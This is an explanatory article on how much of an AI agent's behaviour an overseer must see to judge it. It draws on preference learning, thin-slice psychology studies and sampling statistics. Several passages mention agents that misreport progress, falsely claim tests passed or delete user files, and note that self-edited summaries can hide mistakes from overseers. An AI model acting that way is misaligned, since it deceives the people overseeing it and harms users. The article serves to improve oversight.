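# How much observed behavior a human needs to judge an AI agent reliably

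## What an overseer sees and what the judgment is for

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal in steps, making an observation and choosing an action at each one. People judge agents to train them or to decide whether to trust them with a task. The person judging, called the overseer, usually sees only part of what the agent did, because agents act faster and for longer than anyone can watch. How much the overseer needs to see depends on what they are trying to find out.

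In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared pairs of video clips, each a second and a half long, of a simulated robot called Hopper. Their instructions told them to prefer the clip in which the robot's center moved further to the right and, if the two were roughly level on that, the one in which the center was higher. Contractors made several hundred to several thousand comparisons for each task in the study. Another overseer might have a record of several hundred steps by a coding agent that was supposed to repair a program. The program still fails its tests, and the overseer wants to know where the agent went wrong.

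A trajectory is the full sequence of what an agent observed and did in one attempt at a task. A segment is a continuous part of a trajectory, and a clip is a segment as the overseer sees it, usually as video. For an agent built on a language model, the trajectory is presented as text, called a transcript. A transcript typically contains the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls (such as requests to run a command or open a file) and the tools' output, according to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. The institute describes a transcript as dozens of pages long, and some of its own are as long as a novel. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, the agent took more than 1,000 steps in one run.

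Context is anything the overseer learns from outside the clip, such as the agent's goal, what happened before and after it, and what the agent could see at the time. A label is any judgment that someone records, such as a preference between two clips, a rating, or a mark against a faulty step.

### How a preference between two clips trains an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a number attached to each step. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for that number. A person could watch the agent and assign it, but Christiano and colleagues say such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much to rate by hand. So they used a limited set of human labels to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how good each step is. The agent then learns from those predictions.

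Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent produces trajectories, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it toward behavior that the reward model scores highly. In the second, the system cuts pairs of clips from those trajectories and sends them to the overseer, who can choose the left clip, choose the right one, call a tie or answer "can't tell". In the third, the system refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, leaving out the "can't tell" answers. The updated reward model changes what the agent does, which produces new behavior to compare.

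To get from a choice between clips to a number for each step, the system needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Add up the predicted rewards of all the steps in the first clip and call the sum $R_1$; do the same for the second and call it $R_2$. The model then gives the probability that the overseer prefers the first clip as

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

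The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the sums, and recent work such as *RENEW* (2026) still writes the model this way. If the sums are 3 and 2, the difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, so the model gives a 73% probability that the overseer picks the first clip. Equal sums give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so sums of 103 and 102 also give 73%. The two clips should therefore have the same number of steps, because otherwise a constant added to every step's reward would favor the longer clip.

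Christiano and colleagues made one correction for human error, by assuming that the overseer answers at random 10% of the time. In the example, this assumption lowers the prediction from 73% to about 71%. It also caps the prediction at 95%, however large the gap in reward.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its predictions to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the overseer's choice. In the example (leaving the 10% aside), the penalty is 0.31 if she picks the first clip and 1.31 if she picks the second, so a less probable choice leads to a larger revision. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip and pulls the two sums closer together.

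The formula uses only the sum of the predicted rewards for the steps in each clip. If the overseer picks the first clip, the label pushes up the predicted reward of every step in it equally, including a step in which the robot stumbled. A clip whose steps are all mildly good can add up to 3, and so can one with an excellent move worth 5 and a blunder worth −2, so one label is not enough to distinguish them. The reward model learns that stumbling is bad only because overseers tend to reject the many other clips that contain stumbles.

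Language models learn from preferences in much the same way. In Lambert's account, developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The overseer usually compares two whole answers, and the reward model gives each answer a single score. Developers can instead train a process reward model, which scores every step of a chain of reasoning, but then somebody or something has to label every step.

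### Four judgments

The contractor comparing clips of Hopper and the man reading the coding transcript are answering different questions. In practice, overseers make at least four kinds of judgment, which differ greatly in what the overseer needs to see.

The narrowest judgment is which of two clips is better. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For video games, they added that it did not matter how the agent had got into its situation, or whether one agent had more lives left than the other. Under those rules, a contractor who understands the task needs almost nothing beyond the clips. If the robot in the preferred clip falls a second after the clip ends, the label is still correct, because it covers only what the clip shows. The fall can count against the agent in another clip that includes it.

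An overseer may instead want to know how good the agent is on average. They can't learn this from a single trajectory, however closely they read it, because the average covers all the attempts the agent might make. The AI Security Institute most often reports an average pass rate, the fraction of attempts in which an agent solved its task. Computing a pass rate requires many attempts but very little information about each, sometimes only whether the final result passes a test. When the overseer is judging style or care, which no test captures, they also have to read parts of the attempts, and it matters whether those excerpts are typical.

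Whether an agent ever does something unacceptable is a separate question from how well it performs on average. The institute notes that two agents with similar pass rates can differ in safety because one may be more prone to take disruptive actions or misreport its progress. An overseer who clearly sees an agent delete a user's files once knows that it can act unacceptably. No number of harmless excerpts can rule this out, because the deletion may take up one step in one attempt out of hundreds, and even excerpts that accurately represent the agent's usual conduct can omit that step.

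The man with the failed coding run needs to diagnose which step caused the failure. Under the annotation guidelines in *CodeTracer* (2026), a project on tracing coding agents' failures, the annotator starts at the failing test and finds the step just before it that produced the error. He then asks which earlier decision led to that step, and keeps going back until the preceding steps contain no error or the cause lies outside the agent's own decisions. If the chain ends at one of the agent's decisions, that decision is responsible for the failure.

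Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar notion in *Failure as a Process*. They define a step as one turn with one piece of reasoning and one action, and use "error" for a problematic step and "failure" for the final outcome. The decisive error is the one that determines the failure, and it need not be the first error in the run. In their example, the agent commits the decisive error at step 4 and the run cannot be recovered after step 7, but nothing visibly goes wrong until a check at step 14. Someone who saw only steps 12 to 16 would see the symptom but not its cause, while someone who saw only steps 2 to 6 might notice an odd decision but couldn't know that the agent would never correct it. The annotators therefore label the decisive error after seeing the full trajectory. This is still difficult, as *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that people find it hard to identify faulty steps in long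 runs.

More text is not always better. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) distinguish questions about a single message, a whole transcript and a population of transcripts. They call reading everything in a large dataset impractical. For a particular moment of interest, they suggest that the surrounding context, say five turns before and five after, can help more than the entire transcript. That advice suits an overseer who already knows where to look. The annotator tracing a failure backward usually doesn't, and the decisive step may lie outside that window.

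### What a longer excerpt buys, and what it costs

Label cost is the human time or money that one label takes. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds for the average comparison. A thousand segments form 499,500 pairs, so comparing them all at four seconds a pair would take about 555 hours. Labeling every pair is infeasible, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) observes, so training methods fix a budget of comparisons in advance. Transcripts take far longer to judge. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites one setup in which coding agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In ordinary English prose, that would be roughly 100,000 words, which would take one reader most of a working day.

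Judgment accuracy is how closely a judgment matches an independent standard of what is true or good. The standard can be the reward built into a simulated task or a set of tests for a coding agent. Often there is no such standard, and the best substitute is a more careful judgment by someone who saw more. The length of the observed behavior is also only one limit on accuracy. The original robot tasks penalized large turning forces at the joints, which do not show up on video. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because an overseer could not have judged it even after watching for an hour.

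Reliability is how consistently judgments agree, either across judges who saw the same excerpt or across different excerpts of the same agent's behavior. Researchers often report agreement between two judges as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two overseers give the same label 80% of the time and would match 50% of the time by chance, their agreement is 30 points above chance out of a possible 50, which gives a kappa of 0.6.

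High reliability does not guarantee accuracy. Reliability measures whether annotators are consistent with one another, not whether their ratings capture the thing of interest (Narayanan, 2026, *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*). In a classroom example from *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), observers who count raised hands as a sign of engagement will agree closely, but they will all miss the students who are engaged and quiet.

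Short clips can also lead every evaluator to the same mistake. If ten people see only the second and a half in which a robot lunges forward, all ten may call it good running, then change their minds when they see it topple in the next second. Asking more people helps reduce noise, the random scatter in their answers, but it doesn't correct an error they all share because they saw the same incomplete clip.

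The remaining term, credit assignment, means working out which actions in a trajectory caused it to be judged good or bad. In reinforcement learning research, this is a problem for the learning algorithm. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt, 2023) describes it as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. Zhang shows how longer trajectories make the problem worse. When the only feedback is that a whole run failed, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

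These quantities trade off against one another as clips get longer. Ignoring the time she spends deciding, an overseer with one hour of viewing time can compare 1,200 pairs of 1.5-second clips or 60 pairs of 30-second clips. The longer clips show her what the lunge led to, so each judgment is more likely to be right about the agent's conduct as a whole, but she produces a twentieth as many labels. Each label also covers more behavior. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, 1.5 seconds amounted to between 15 and 60 steps, so at the same rate a single label on a 30-second clip would cover 300 to 1,200 steps. Reliability could rise or fall with longer clips. Overseers would no longer have to guess how a maneuver ends, but a long clip may mix good and bad stretches, and people can weigh those differently.

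Labeling every step would assign credit most precisely, but it would take the most labeling effort and give the overseer the least behavior to judge each time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) treat single steps and whole trajectories as two ends of one scale. They divide each trajectory into equal segments, collect one label per segment, and study how the number of segments affects learning. Christiano and colleagues had already encountered this trade-off in practice, finding that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame.

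## Experiments on judging people from short excerpts

Like overseers of AI agents, psychologists who study teachers, therapists or couples have hours of recorded behavior to review. To save time, many show judges only a short excerpt, called a thin slice if it lasts less than about five minutes. Most of their experiments concern what a person is generally like, which corresponds to an agent's average conduct. Very few concern a single bad act or the cause of a failure.

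### The 1992 meta-analysis

*Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) pooled 44 studies in which untrained judges saw no more than five minutes of a person's behavior. Some of the studies shared participants, which left 38 independent results. The judges rated people on qualities such as warmth, anxiety or honesty. Ambady and Rosenthal checked how closely these ratings matched a separate standard, such as whether a participant was actually lying, whether a patient had depression, or how a supervisor rated a therapist. They left out studies whose only standard was people's descriptions of themselves.

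The average correlation between rating and standard was .39, and the 38 results ranged from .10 to .87. A correlation, written r, is 0 when ratings carry no information about the standard and 1 when the two rise together in a perfect straight line.

To show what .39 means in practice, Ambady and Rosenthal used the binomial effect size display. In this display, judges sort 200 people, of whom 100 turn out well and 100 badly, into two piles of 100. A correlation of r means that they put 50 + 50r percent of the people in the right pile. W. W. Norton's *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with 65 right and 35 wrong, which is r = .30. For r = .39, about 70% are right. Ambady and Rosenthal compared this with "about 30%" when no slices are available, which exaggerates the gain, because judges who sorted people blindly would still get half of them right. The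 slices therefore raise accuracy from 50% to about 70%.

An overseer who has to pick the better of two agents needs a slightly different number. Suppose ratings and outcomes both follow bell curves, and take two people at random. The one with the higher rating also has the better outcome with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

which comes to 63% for r = .39. That is useful if there are many such decisions to make, but it's weak grounds for any one of them.

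The .39 also applies to groups of judges, because researchers averaged the ratings of everyone who watched, typically a few dozen people, before comparing them with the standard. Averaging cancels much of each judge's error, so a single viewer would do worse.

Ambady and Rosenthal's best-known finding is that accuracy showed no significant trend with length of exposure. The mean correlation was .33 for exposures under 30 seconds, .44 for 30 to 60 seconds and .39 for one to two minutes. For the three longer bands, up to five minutes, it was .24, .39 and .45. They concluded that judgments from less than half a minute may be as accurate as judgments from five minutes.

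This is a weak test of whether length matters. Only eight of the 38 results came from exposures longer than two minutes, and the .24 comes from a single result. In their review of the field, *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, Murphy and Hall (2021) point out a bigger problem, which is that the studies with long clips also had different participants and outcomes from the studies with short ones. If researchers tended to use short clips for easy judgments and long clips for hard ones, accuracy could look flat even if every judge would have gained from seeing more.

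Ambady and Rosenthal's own data show how misleading comparisons across studies can be. In one such comparison, judges who saw a person's face and body reached .54, while judges who also heard the person speak reached only .28. But three of the studies tested both conditions, and in those the judges who also heard speech did better, at .42 against .24. Neither difference was statistically significant, but they point in opposite directions, and the comparison within studies deserves more trust.

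### Silent clips of teachers

In their next paper, *Half a Minute* (1993), Ambady and Rosenthal varied the length of the excerpts themselves. They took videotapes of 13 graduate students teaching university classes of about an hour. From each tape they cut three silent ten-second clips, one each from the first ten minutes, the middle and the last ten minutes. Nine undergraduates who had never met the teachers rated them on 15 qualities, such as confidence, warmth and competence. The researchers combined these ratings into one overall score and compared it with the ratings that each teacher's own students gave at the end of the semester.

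The correlation was .76, and it fell only to .74 when the researchers controlled for physical attractiveness. In a second sample, of 13 high school teachers, the correlation with the principal's ratings was .68. Ambady and Rosenthal then had the clips cut to five and two seconds and showed them to new judges.

| Length of each clip (three per teacher) | University teachers | High school teachers | Combined |
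|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | .76 | .68 | .72 |
| 5 seconds | .44 | .47 | .46 |
| 2 seconds | .71 | .31 | .54 |

Thirteen teachers are too few to establish the paper's famous claim that six seconds in total did as well as thirty. None of the differences between lengths was statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval around .76 runs from about .36 to .92, and the one around .44 from about −.15 to .80. With intervals this wide, the study could easily have missed a large benefit from longer clips, and the ten-second clips did score highest in both samples.

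The accuracy also depended on averaging several judges' ratings. The average of nine judges' overall ratings had a reliability of .85, compared with only .36 for a single judge's. By the usual correction for unreliable measurement, one judge would have reached a correlation of about .5 instead of .76. An overseer therefore can't expect results like Ambady and Rosenthal's from one viewer watching short clips.

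Strangers' ratings of silent clips predicted students' ratings of their teachers, but both are partly impressions of the teacher's manner. Ambady and Rosenthal cite evidence that student ratings correlate with how much students learn, but they didn't measure learning. The study showed that strangers and students form similar impressions, but not that strangers can recognize good instruction in six seconds.

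### Longer and shorter views of the same people

A fairer way to test the effect of length is to show the same people to different judges for different amounts of time. Carney, Colvin and Hall, in *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions* (2007), filmed college students talking with a stranger of the opposite sex for five minutes. They selected 30 of these students, and 334 judges each watched ten of them for 5, 20, 45, 60 or 300 seconds. The judges rated the students' mood, intelligence and "Big Five" traits, the broad dimensions psychologists use to describe personality.

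The standard for personality was a questionnaire that the student, friends and parents had filled in. For intelligence it was a 12-minute test, and for mood it was trained coders' assessment of the video. Carney and colleagues computed each judge's correlation across the ten students, then averaged over judges. Their figures are therefore averages for individual viewers and are not directly comparable with the .39 for groups.

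| Quality judged | 5 s | 20 s | 45 s | 60 s | 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .22 | .41 | .46 | .52 | .55 |
| Conscientiousness | .21 | .26 | .28 | .34 | .39 |
| Agreeableness | .04 | .09 | .12 | .17 | .21 |
| Neuroticism | .14 | .19 | .25 | .22 | .29 |
| Openness | .10 | .22 | .20 | .16 | .21 |
| Positive mood | .06 | .28 | .25 | .20 | .26 |
| Negative mood | .31 | .35 | .31 | .33 | .28 |
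| Intelligence | .24 | .20 | .22 | .24 | .21 |
| Average | .17 | .25 | .26 | .28 | .31 |

On average, longer clips improved accuracy, but with sharply diminishing returns. Going from 5 to 20 seconds added .08, and going from one minute to five minutes added .03. Carney and colleagues recommend 60 seconds as the best trade-off between accuracy and clip length.

The average combines very different patterns. Judges more than doubled their accuracy on extraversion between 5 and 60 seconds, and a five-second excerpt may show an outgoing person only listening. They judged negative mood as accurately from 5 seconds as from 300. Accuracy on intelligence didn't improve with longer excerpts either, probably because small talk with a stranger contains few signs of it however long one watches. A lack of improvement can therefore mean that the shortest excerpt was enough or that the whole recording lacked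 what the judge needed.

The averages in the five-minute column are also uncertain because only 24 judges watched the full conversation, compared with 73 to 82 at each shorter length, and each judge's score is based on ten people. For any one trait, chance alone could move the 24-judge average by roughly .15 in either direction, so a moderate gain beyond the first minute remains possible.

Much longer exposure seems to improve judgments only slightly, if at all. Carney and colleagues cite an experiment by Blackman and Funder (1998) in which agreement between observers and the people they judged rose from .22 after 5 to 10 minutes of video to .26 after 25 to 30 minutes. According to Murphy and Hall, the 15-to-20-minute group did almost no better than the 5-to-10-minute group. Murphy and Hall also describe a study by Letzring and colleagues (2006) in which people judged someone's personality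 no more accurately after three hours of conversation than after 50 minutes.

Krzyzaniak and colleagues (2019), whose experiment is also in Murphy and Hall's review, compared 431 judges' accuracy after 30 seconds, one minute, three minutes and five minutes of video. They found no overall improvement with length. Extraversion again became easier to judge with more video, while accuracy on openness fell. They measured accuracy by whether judges saw how a person differed from the average person. This is stricter than checking whether a description fits, because many flattering descriptions fit nearly everybody.

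All of these experiments used video. Murphy and Hall know of only one experiment that varied the length of a text, which is closer to the transcripts that overseers of language-model agents read. In that experiment, Hall and colleagues (2021) divided college students' two-page personal narratives into fifths and asked readers to judge the writers' personalities. Readers generally judged extraversion, agreeableness and openness more accurately when they read more. For neuroticism, readers of every partial version were more accurate than readers of the complete narrative, because the last fifth gave readers no accuracy and lowered the accuracy of the whole.

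### When a minute stands in for the whole

Sometimes researchers want to measure what a person did rather than collect impressions of them. Trained coders count smiles or time how long the person looks at their partner, and the researchers hope that measurements from one minute will represent the full recording.

In *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions* (2019), Murphy and colleagues ran this comparison in five studies, with six behaviors: nodding, smiling, gesturing, gazing, touching oneself and speaking time. They correlated measurements of each behavior with 33 other variables, using both single minutes and the full five-minute video. Single minutes predicted the variables somewhat less well than the full video, but the first two minutes together predicted them almost as well for five of the six behaviors.

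Wang and colleagues (2020) found a similar result with 60 people who each talked for five minutes with a member of the research team. According to Murphy and Hall, ratings of a single minute predicted other variables less well than ratings of all five, while two or three minutes did about as well as five. It made little difference whether one rater scored all five minutes of a conversation or a different rater scored each minute.

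Whether a shorter excerpt that predicts about as well as a longer one is good enough depends on the use. Murphy and Hall give the example of a behavior that correlates .30 with some outcome when measured over five minutes and .26 when measured over one. Only some researchers will accept that loss to save coding time. Murphy and Hall advise looking at the size of the loss and ignoring whether it is statistically significant, because significance depends heavily on the number of participants.

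One minute of behavior can represent the rest only if people keep their places relative to one another, so that whoever smiles most in one minute also smiles a lot in the others. Murphy, Hall and colleagues (2015) examined this in four studies in *Reliability and validity of nonverbal thin slices in social interactions*. They also cite an earlier experiment with 15-minute conversations, in which behavior in a single minute correlated .68 on average with behavior in the rest. In their own data, gaze and nodding were consistent from slice to slice, but speaking time was not. Murphy and Hall note in their review that speaking time in one slice did not reasonably predict speaking time in any other. This makes sense because people in a conversation take turns, and someone who talks through the second minute may well listen through the third.

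These correlations concern only rank order. Murphy, Hall and colleagues set aside the question of whether people smile more at the start of a conversation than in the middle. An overseer could rely on this kind of consistency to judge which of two agents asks for confirmation more often. To learn how often an agent asks, the overseer would also need an excerpt from a typical stretch of its behavior.

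It matters where the excerpt comes from. In Carney and colleagues' experiment, judges generally did worst with excerpts from the first minute. Those who saw five seconds from the first minute judged extraversion with almost no accuracy (.02), while those who saw five seconds from the third minute reached .42. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that strangers are awkward at first and act more like themselves once they settle in. With a full 60 seconds, location no longer mattered for extraversion (.50, .55 and .51 for the first, third and fifth minutes), though it still mattered for intelligence and positive mood.

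Other studies also support skipping the opening. In one study of counseling sessions, five-minute slices worked best when they came after the first five minutes. But Wang and colleagues found no clear pattern in which minute was best, and Murphy and Hall mention medical visits and technical support calls in which researchers could predict a lot about the outcome for the patient or customer from the first minute or two. An opening may strongly affect what follows even if it is a poor sample of someone's usual behavior.

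James and colleagues (2012) provide the clearest counterexample to using slices. They recorded mothers playing with their deaf children for 18 minutes and found that three-minute slices did not represent the session, even though three minutes is long by the standards of this research. They reported that coding only three minutes would have led them to considerably different conclusions. Play moves from one activity to another, so one stretch may be a poor guide to the next. A coding agent that reads files, then edits them, then runs tests presents the same difficulty.

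### Surgeons and therapists

Judging whether someone is warm or outgoing is quite different from judging whether an agent does its job well. Judging a surgeon's work is a closer comparison. In laparoscopic surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts and watches a camera image from inside the body, so the video shows the work but usually not the surgeon.

One American team tested how far surgical footage can be condensed. They edited the critical portion of 18 recorded operations, three each of six common types, in four ways. Two versions were a custom edit and a condensed cut, and the other two kept only the first 20 seconds or the first 10 seconds of every minute. Typical lengths ranged from about four and a half minutes for the 10-second version to ten and a half for the condensed cut. Viewers without surgical expertise then scored the surgeons' skill online.

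The median scores were almost identical, between 15.7 and 16.0. After statistical adjustment, the mechanical versions scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than the custom edit. Discarding five-sixths of the footage by a fixed rule, regardless of content, therefore gave nearly the same scores as an edit by someone who knew what to keep. This is encouraging for an overseer who doesn't know which parts matter. However, all four versions started from the critical portion, which someone had to pick out first. The study also had no full-length version for comparison, and similar average scores don't guarantee that each surgeon would receive the same score.

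Khazali, Bachi and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of GLVS (Generic Laparoscopic Video Scoring System)*, used full-length videos of surgery as well as excerpts. They collected recordings of 17 gynecological operations from surgeons taking a master's course, who had already cut each recording to four minutes for an exam. The full videos had a median length of 31 minutes, and the longest ran an hour and 44 minutes. Two experts scored both versions of every video, then scored them all again at least three weeks later under new file names. The GLVS scale covers tissue handling, coordination, speed and safety, with safety counting double, for a total of 100 points.

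Khazali and colleagues found that the experts agreed more about the short, edited videos than the full ones when each expert's scores were averaged over two rounds. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two scorers match perfectly and around 0 when their scores are unrelated. The averaged scores gave .60 for the edited videos and .17 for the full ones. In the first round alone, the figures were .64 for edited and −.24 for full, but in the second they were .38 for edited and .60 for full. The conclusion is only tentative because the results changed this much between rounds and the study had only 17 operations and two scorers.

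The experts may also have agreed poorly on the full videos simply because they didn't watch them in full. They were free to fast-forward, and in the first round they spent 139 and 93 minutes on nearly ten hours of footage (23% and 16%), or about 8 and 5.5 minutes per operation. Each expert in effect chose their own excerpt, and Khazali and colleagues suggest that one may have skipped an important moment that the other saw. With the edited version, both had to watch the same four minutes from start to finish. The study therefore compares agreement on a shared excerpt with agreement on two different ones, and doesn't show how well the experts would have agreed after watching everything.

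The excerpts could also be unfair despite the better agreement, because the surgeons edited the videos themselves and could leave out their mistakes. Khazali and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the short videos still reflect overall skill because the average scores did not differ significantly. Yet the edited versions scored higher in all four comparisons, by 5 to 10 points out of 100. For three of them, the researchers used a test that ignores that each pair of scores came from the same operation, which makes a real difference harder to detect. The data fit the explanation that self-editing raised scores modestly at least as well as the explanation that it had no effect. Two earlier studies that they cite found that scores for edited surgical videos correlated poorly with those from either live assessment or the full recordings.

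For an overseer, who makes the excerpt may therefore matter more than its length. A fixed rule such as "the first ten seconds of every minute" can miss a blunder by chance, but a surgeon who edits their own exam video has a reason to cut the blunder out. The same concern applies to a language-model agent that summarizes its own run.

Studies of therapy have also measured how much of a session someone has to see to judge it. Caperton and colleagues (2018) studied motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that trained coders assess by classifying each thing the therapist says. Murphy and Hall report that the sessions averaged 28 minutes and that about 8 minutes were enough to measure the therapist's behavior reliably. In a similar study, Carcone and colleagues (2015) divided counseling sessions of 20 to 30 minutes into quarters and drew short slices at random from each. Six two-minute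 slices represented the whole session adequately, and four did only slightly worse.

A minute or two may be enough to judge a five-minute chat, but a half-hour working session takes something like 8 to 12 minutes. Caperton and colleagues compared excerpts with the coding of the full session, so their result means that 8 minutes gave much the same picture of the therapist as 28 minutes. It doesn't show that either picture predicts whether the client got better. It also concerns things therapists do repeatedly, such as asking open questions. If a therapist gave dangerous advice once in 28 minutes, a random 8 minutes would miss it about 70% of the time.

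### When the person is lying

The people in the studies described so far were behaving more or less as usual. But someone who is lying tries to control what the viewer sees. An overseer who suspects an agent of misreporting its work is in a similar position to that viewer.

Sixteen of the 38 results in the 1992 meta-analysis concerned lie detection. In a typical experiment, participants described someone they liked and someone they disliked, first honestly and then while pretending the opposite, and judges rated their honesty from short clips. The mean correlation was .31 for lie detection, .41 for clinical outcomes and .47 for other social outcomes. Ambady and Rosenthal found no significant difference between the three groups, but they mention a critic's observation that accuracy in detecting lies rarely exceeds 65%, when guessing would give 50%.

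More viewing didn't help much here either. In the deception studies, accuracy showed no trend as clip length increased from under 30 seconds to five minutes. Two earlier meta-analyses, which included longer clips, had found correlations of .32 and .45 for judges who could see the face and body and hear the speech. The comparable correlation for thin slices was .24, and the difference was again not significant.

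According to one theory, people can detect lies because liars control their words well but have less control over their faces and bodies, and least over their tone of voice. The evidence is mixed, as the earlier meta-analyses found that hearing the words improved detection. If the theory is even partly right, lies are harder to detect in transcripts, which record only the words.

Unlike judges in the lab, however, the overseer can often check a claim against a record. No record could disprove a participant's false claim to like an acquaintance, but the output of the test command usually disproves a coding agent's false claim that all tests passed. To make that check, the overseer needs an excerpt containing both the claim and the output, which may be hundreds of steps apart. An overseer who sees only the agent's closing message has no record to check and, unlike the lab judges, no face to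 watch.

### From people to AI agents

Thin slices work for people partly because people are consistent. Murphy and Hall cite research showing that personality traits persist across situations, and a teacher who is lively in October will probably be lively in December. Training is meant to change an agent's behavior, so an impression formed from last week's clips may be out of date. A finished agent is steadier, but a few excerpts from one kind of task are still weak evidence of how it handles another.

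People also reveal themselves through expression. In the 1992 data, judges who saw someone's face and body did best, at .54, while those who read transcripts reached .29. These figures come from different studies, so they have the weakness described earlier, but an overseer of a language-model agent has only the transcript. A simulated robot does move, but a viewer who sees confidence in its posture is mistaken.

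Ambady and Rosenthal suggest that humans recognize anger or dominance quickly because doing so once mattered for survival. They add that stereotypes may be partly accurate, and that people may come to behave as others expect. None of this helps a viewer judge software. Even in people, Ambady and Rosenthal expect qualities like dependability, which an overseer often wants to know about, to be harder to see at a glance because judging them takes more inference.

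The objections matter much less when the clip contains the thing to be judged. A contractor comparing two Hopper clips to see which shows more movement to the right can judge the movement directly, without inferring a hidden trait or relying on a face or a stable personality. The closest case in Carney and colleagues' experiment is negative mood. Those judgments were compared with how the student behaved in the same conversation, and they were as accurate after five seconds as after five minutes. Judging a surgeon's skill from footage of the surgery falls between judging visible behavior and inferring a hidden trait, because the viewer can see the work but still has to assume that the missing minutes were similar.

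That assumption is riskier with AI, because viewers use their experience of people to guess at what they haven't seen. Someone who solves a hard physics problem can almost certainly do school arithmetic, so a person who sees a language model do the first will tend to trust it with the second. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people revised their expectations of a model on one question after seeing how it had answered another. People's inferences followed consistent patterns that often didn't match the models' actual strengths and weaknesses. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their good answers made people confident about related questions that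 they then got wrong.

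## How many excerpts are needed: the sampling arithmetic

An overseer with ten minutes to spend on an agent can watch one ten-minute excerpt or ten one-minute excerpts. Most thin-slice experiments varied excerpt length, but the number of excerpts is a separate choice. The right number depends on whether the overseer wants to estimate the agent's average quality or find out if it ever fails in a particular way.

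### Average quality

Suppose an overseer rates one excerpt from each of 20 agents, then a second excerpt from each. The correlation r between the two sets of ratings measures how much one excerpt reveals about an agent's usual standard. If the overseer averages k such excerpts per agent, the reliability of the average is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910. It follows from splitting the variance of the ratings (a measure of their spread) into two parts. Lasting differences between agents account for a share r, and the peculiarities of each excerpt account for the remaining 1 − r. Averaging the ratings of k excerpts doesn't change the first part but divides the second by k. The lasting differences then account for r / (r + (1 − r)/k) of the variance in the averaged ratings. Multiplying top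 and bottom by k gives the formula above.

If single excerpts correlate at .3, the overseer needs ten to reach a reliability of .8, because ten give .81 (3/3.7) and nine give only .79. If they correlate at .6, three are enough (1.8/2.2, or .82). Raising the target to .9 roughly doubles the number needed, to 21 in the first case and six in the second.

Murphy and Hall suggest using the formula to plan a study, with r taken from pilot data or earlier research. In one experiment they review, raters judged rapport in three one-minute slices from the beginning, middle and end of a 15-minute medical interview. The slices correlated at .60 to .82, which would give the three together a reliability of at least .82. But if raters watched the slices one after another, their impression of the first may have carried over to the others and inflated the correlations. If the true correlation were .4, three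 slices would reach only .67. An overseer running a pilot can avoid this carryover by giving each excerpt of an agent to a different judge.

The value of r also depends on which agents the overseer is comparing. One excerpt may easily distinguish a good agent from a poor one but reveal almost nothing about how two successive versions of the same agent differ. If r among such versions is .05, the overseer needs 76 excerpts of each to reach a reliability of .8.

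The formula also assumes that every added excerpt is as informative as the first, which isn't always true of real behavior. In an experiment on 15-minute conversations, covered in Murphy and Hall's review, nodding in randomly chosen minutes matched nodding in the whole conversation less closely as the researchers added minutes, which can't happen under the formula.

Estimating a rate, such as how often an agent asks before deleting a file, takes a different calculation. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb. With at least 36 independent trials and an observed rate between 25% and 75%, the 95% confidence interval extends about $1/\sqrt{n}$ on either side. That margin is about 10 percentage points with 100 excerpts and 5 with 400.

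### Spreading the excerpts out

Neighboring minutes of a run have a lot in common. The agent is working on the same task, perhaps an easy one, and still benefiting or suffering from whatever it did earlier. A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose the ratings of single excerpts have a variance of 10 units. Lasting differences between agents contribute 3 units, differences between runs of the same agent 3, differences between moments in a run 2, and the judge's own inconsistency 2. Excerpts from different runs then correlate at .3. With ten judgments to spend on each agent, an overseer could get very different results:

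| Ten judgments per agent | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Ten judges rate the same excerpt | .37 |
| One judge rates ten excerpts from one run | .47 |
| One judge rates two excerpts from each of five runs | .75 |
| One judge rates one excerpt from each of ten runs | .81 |

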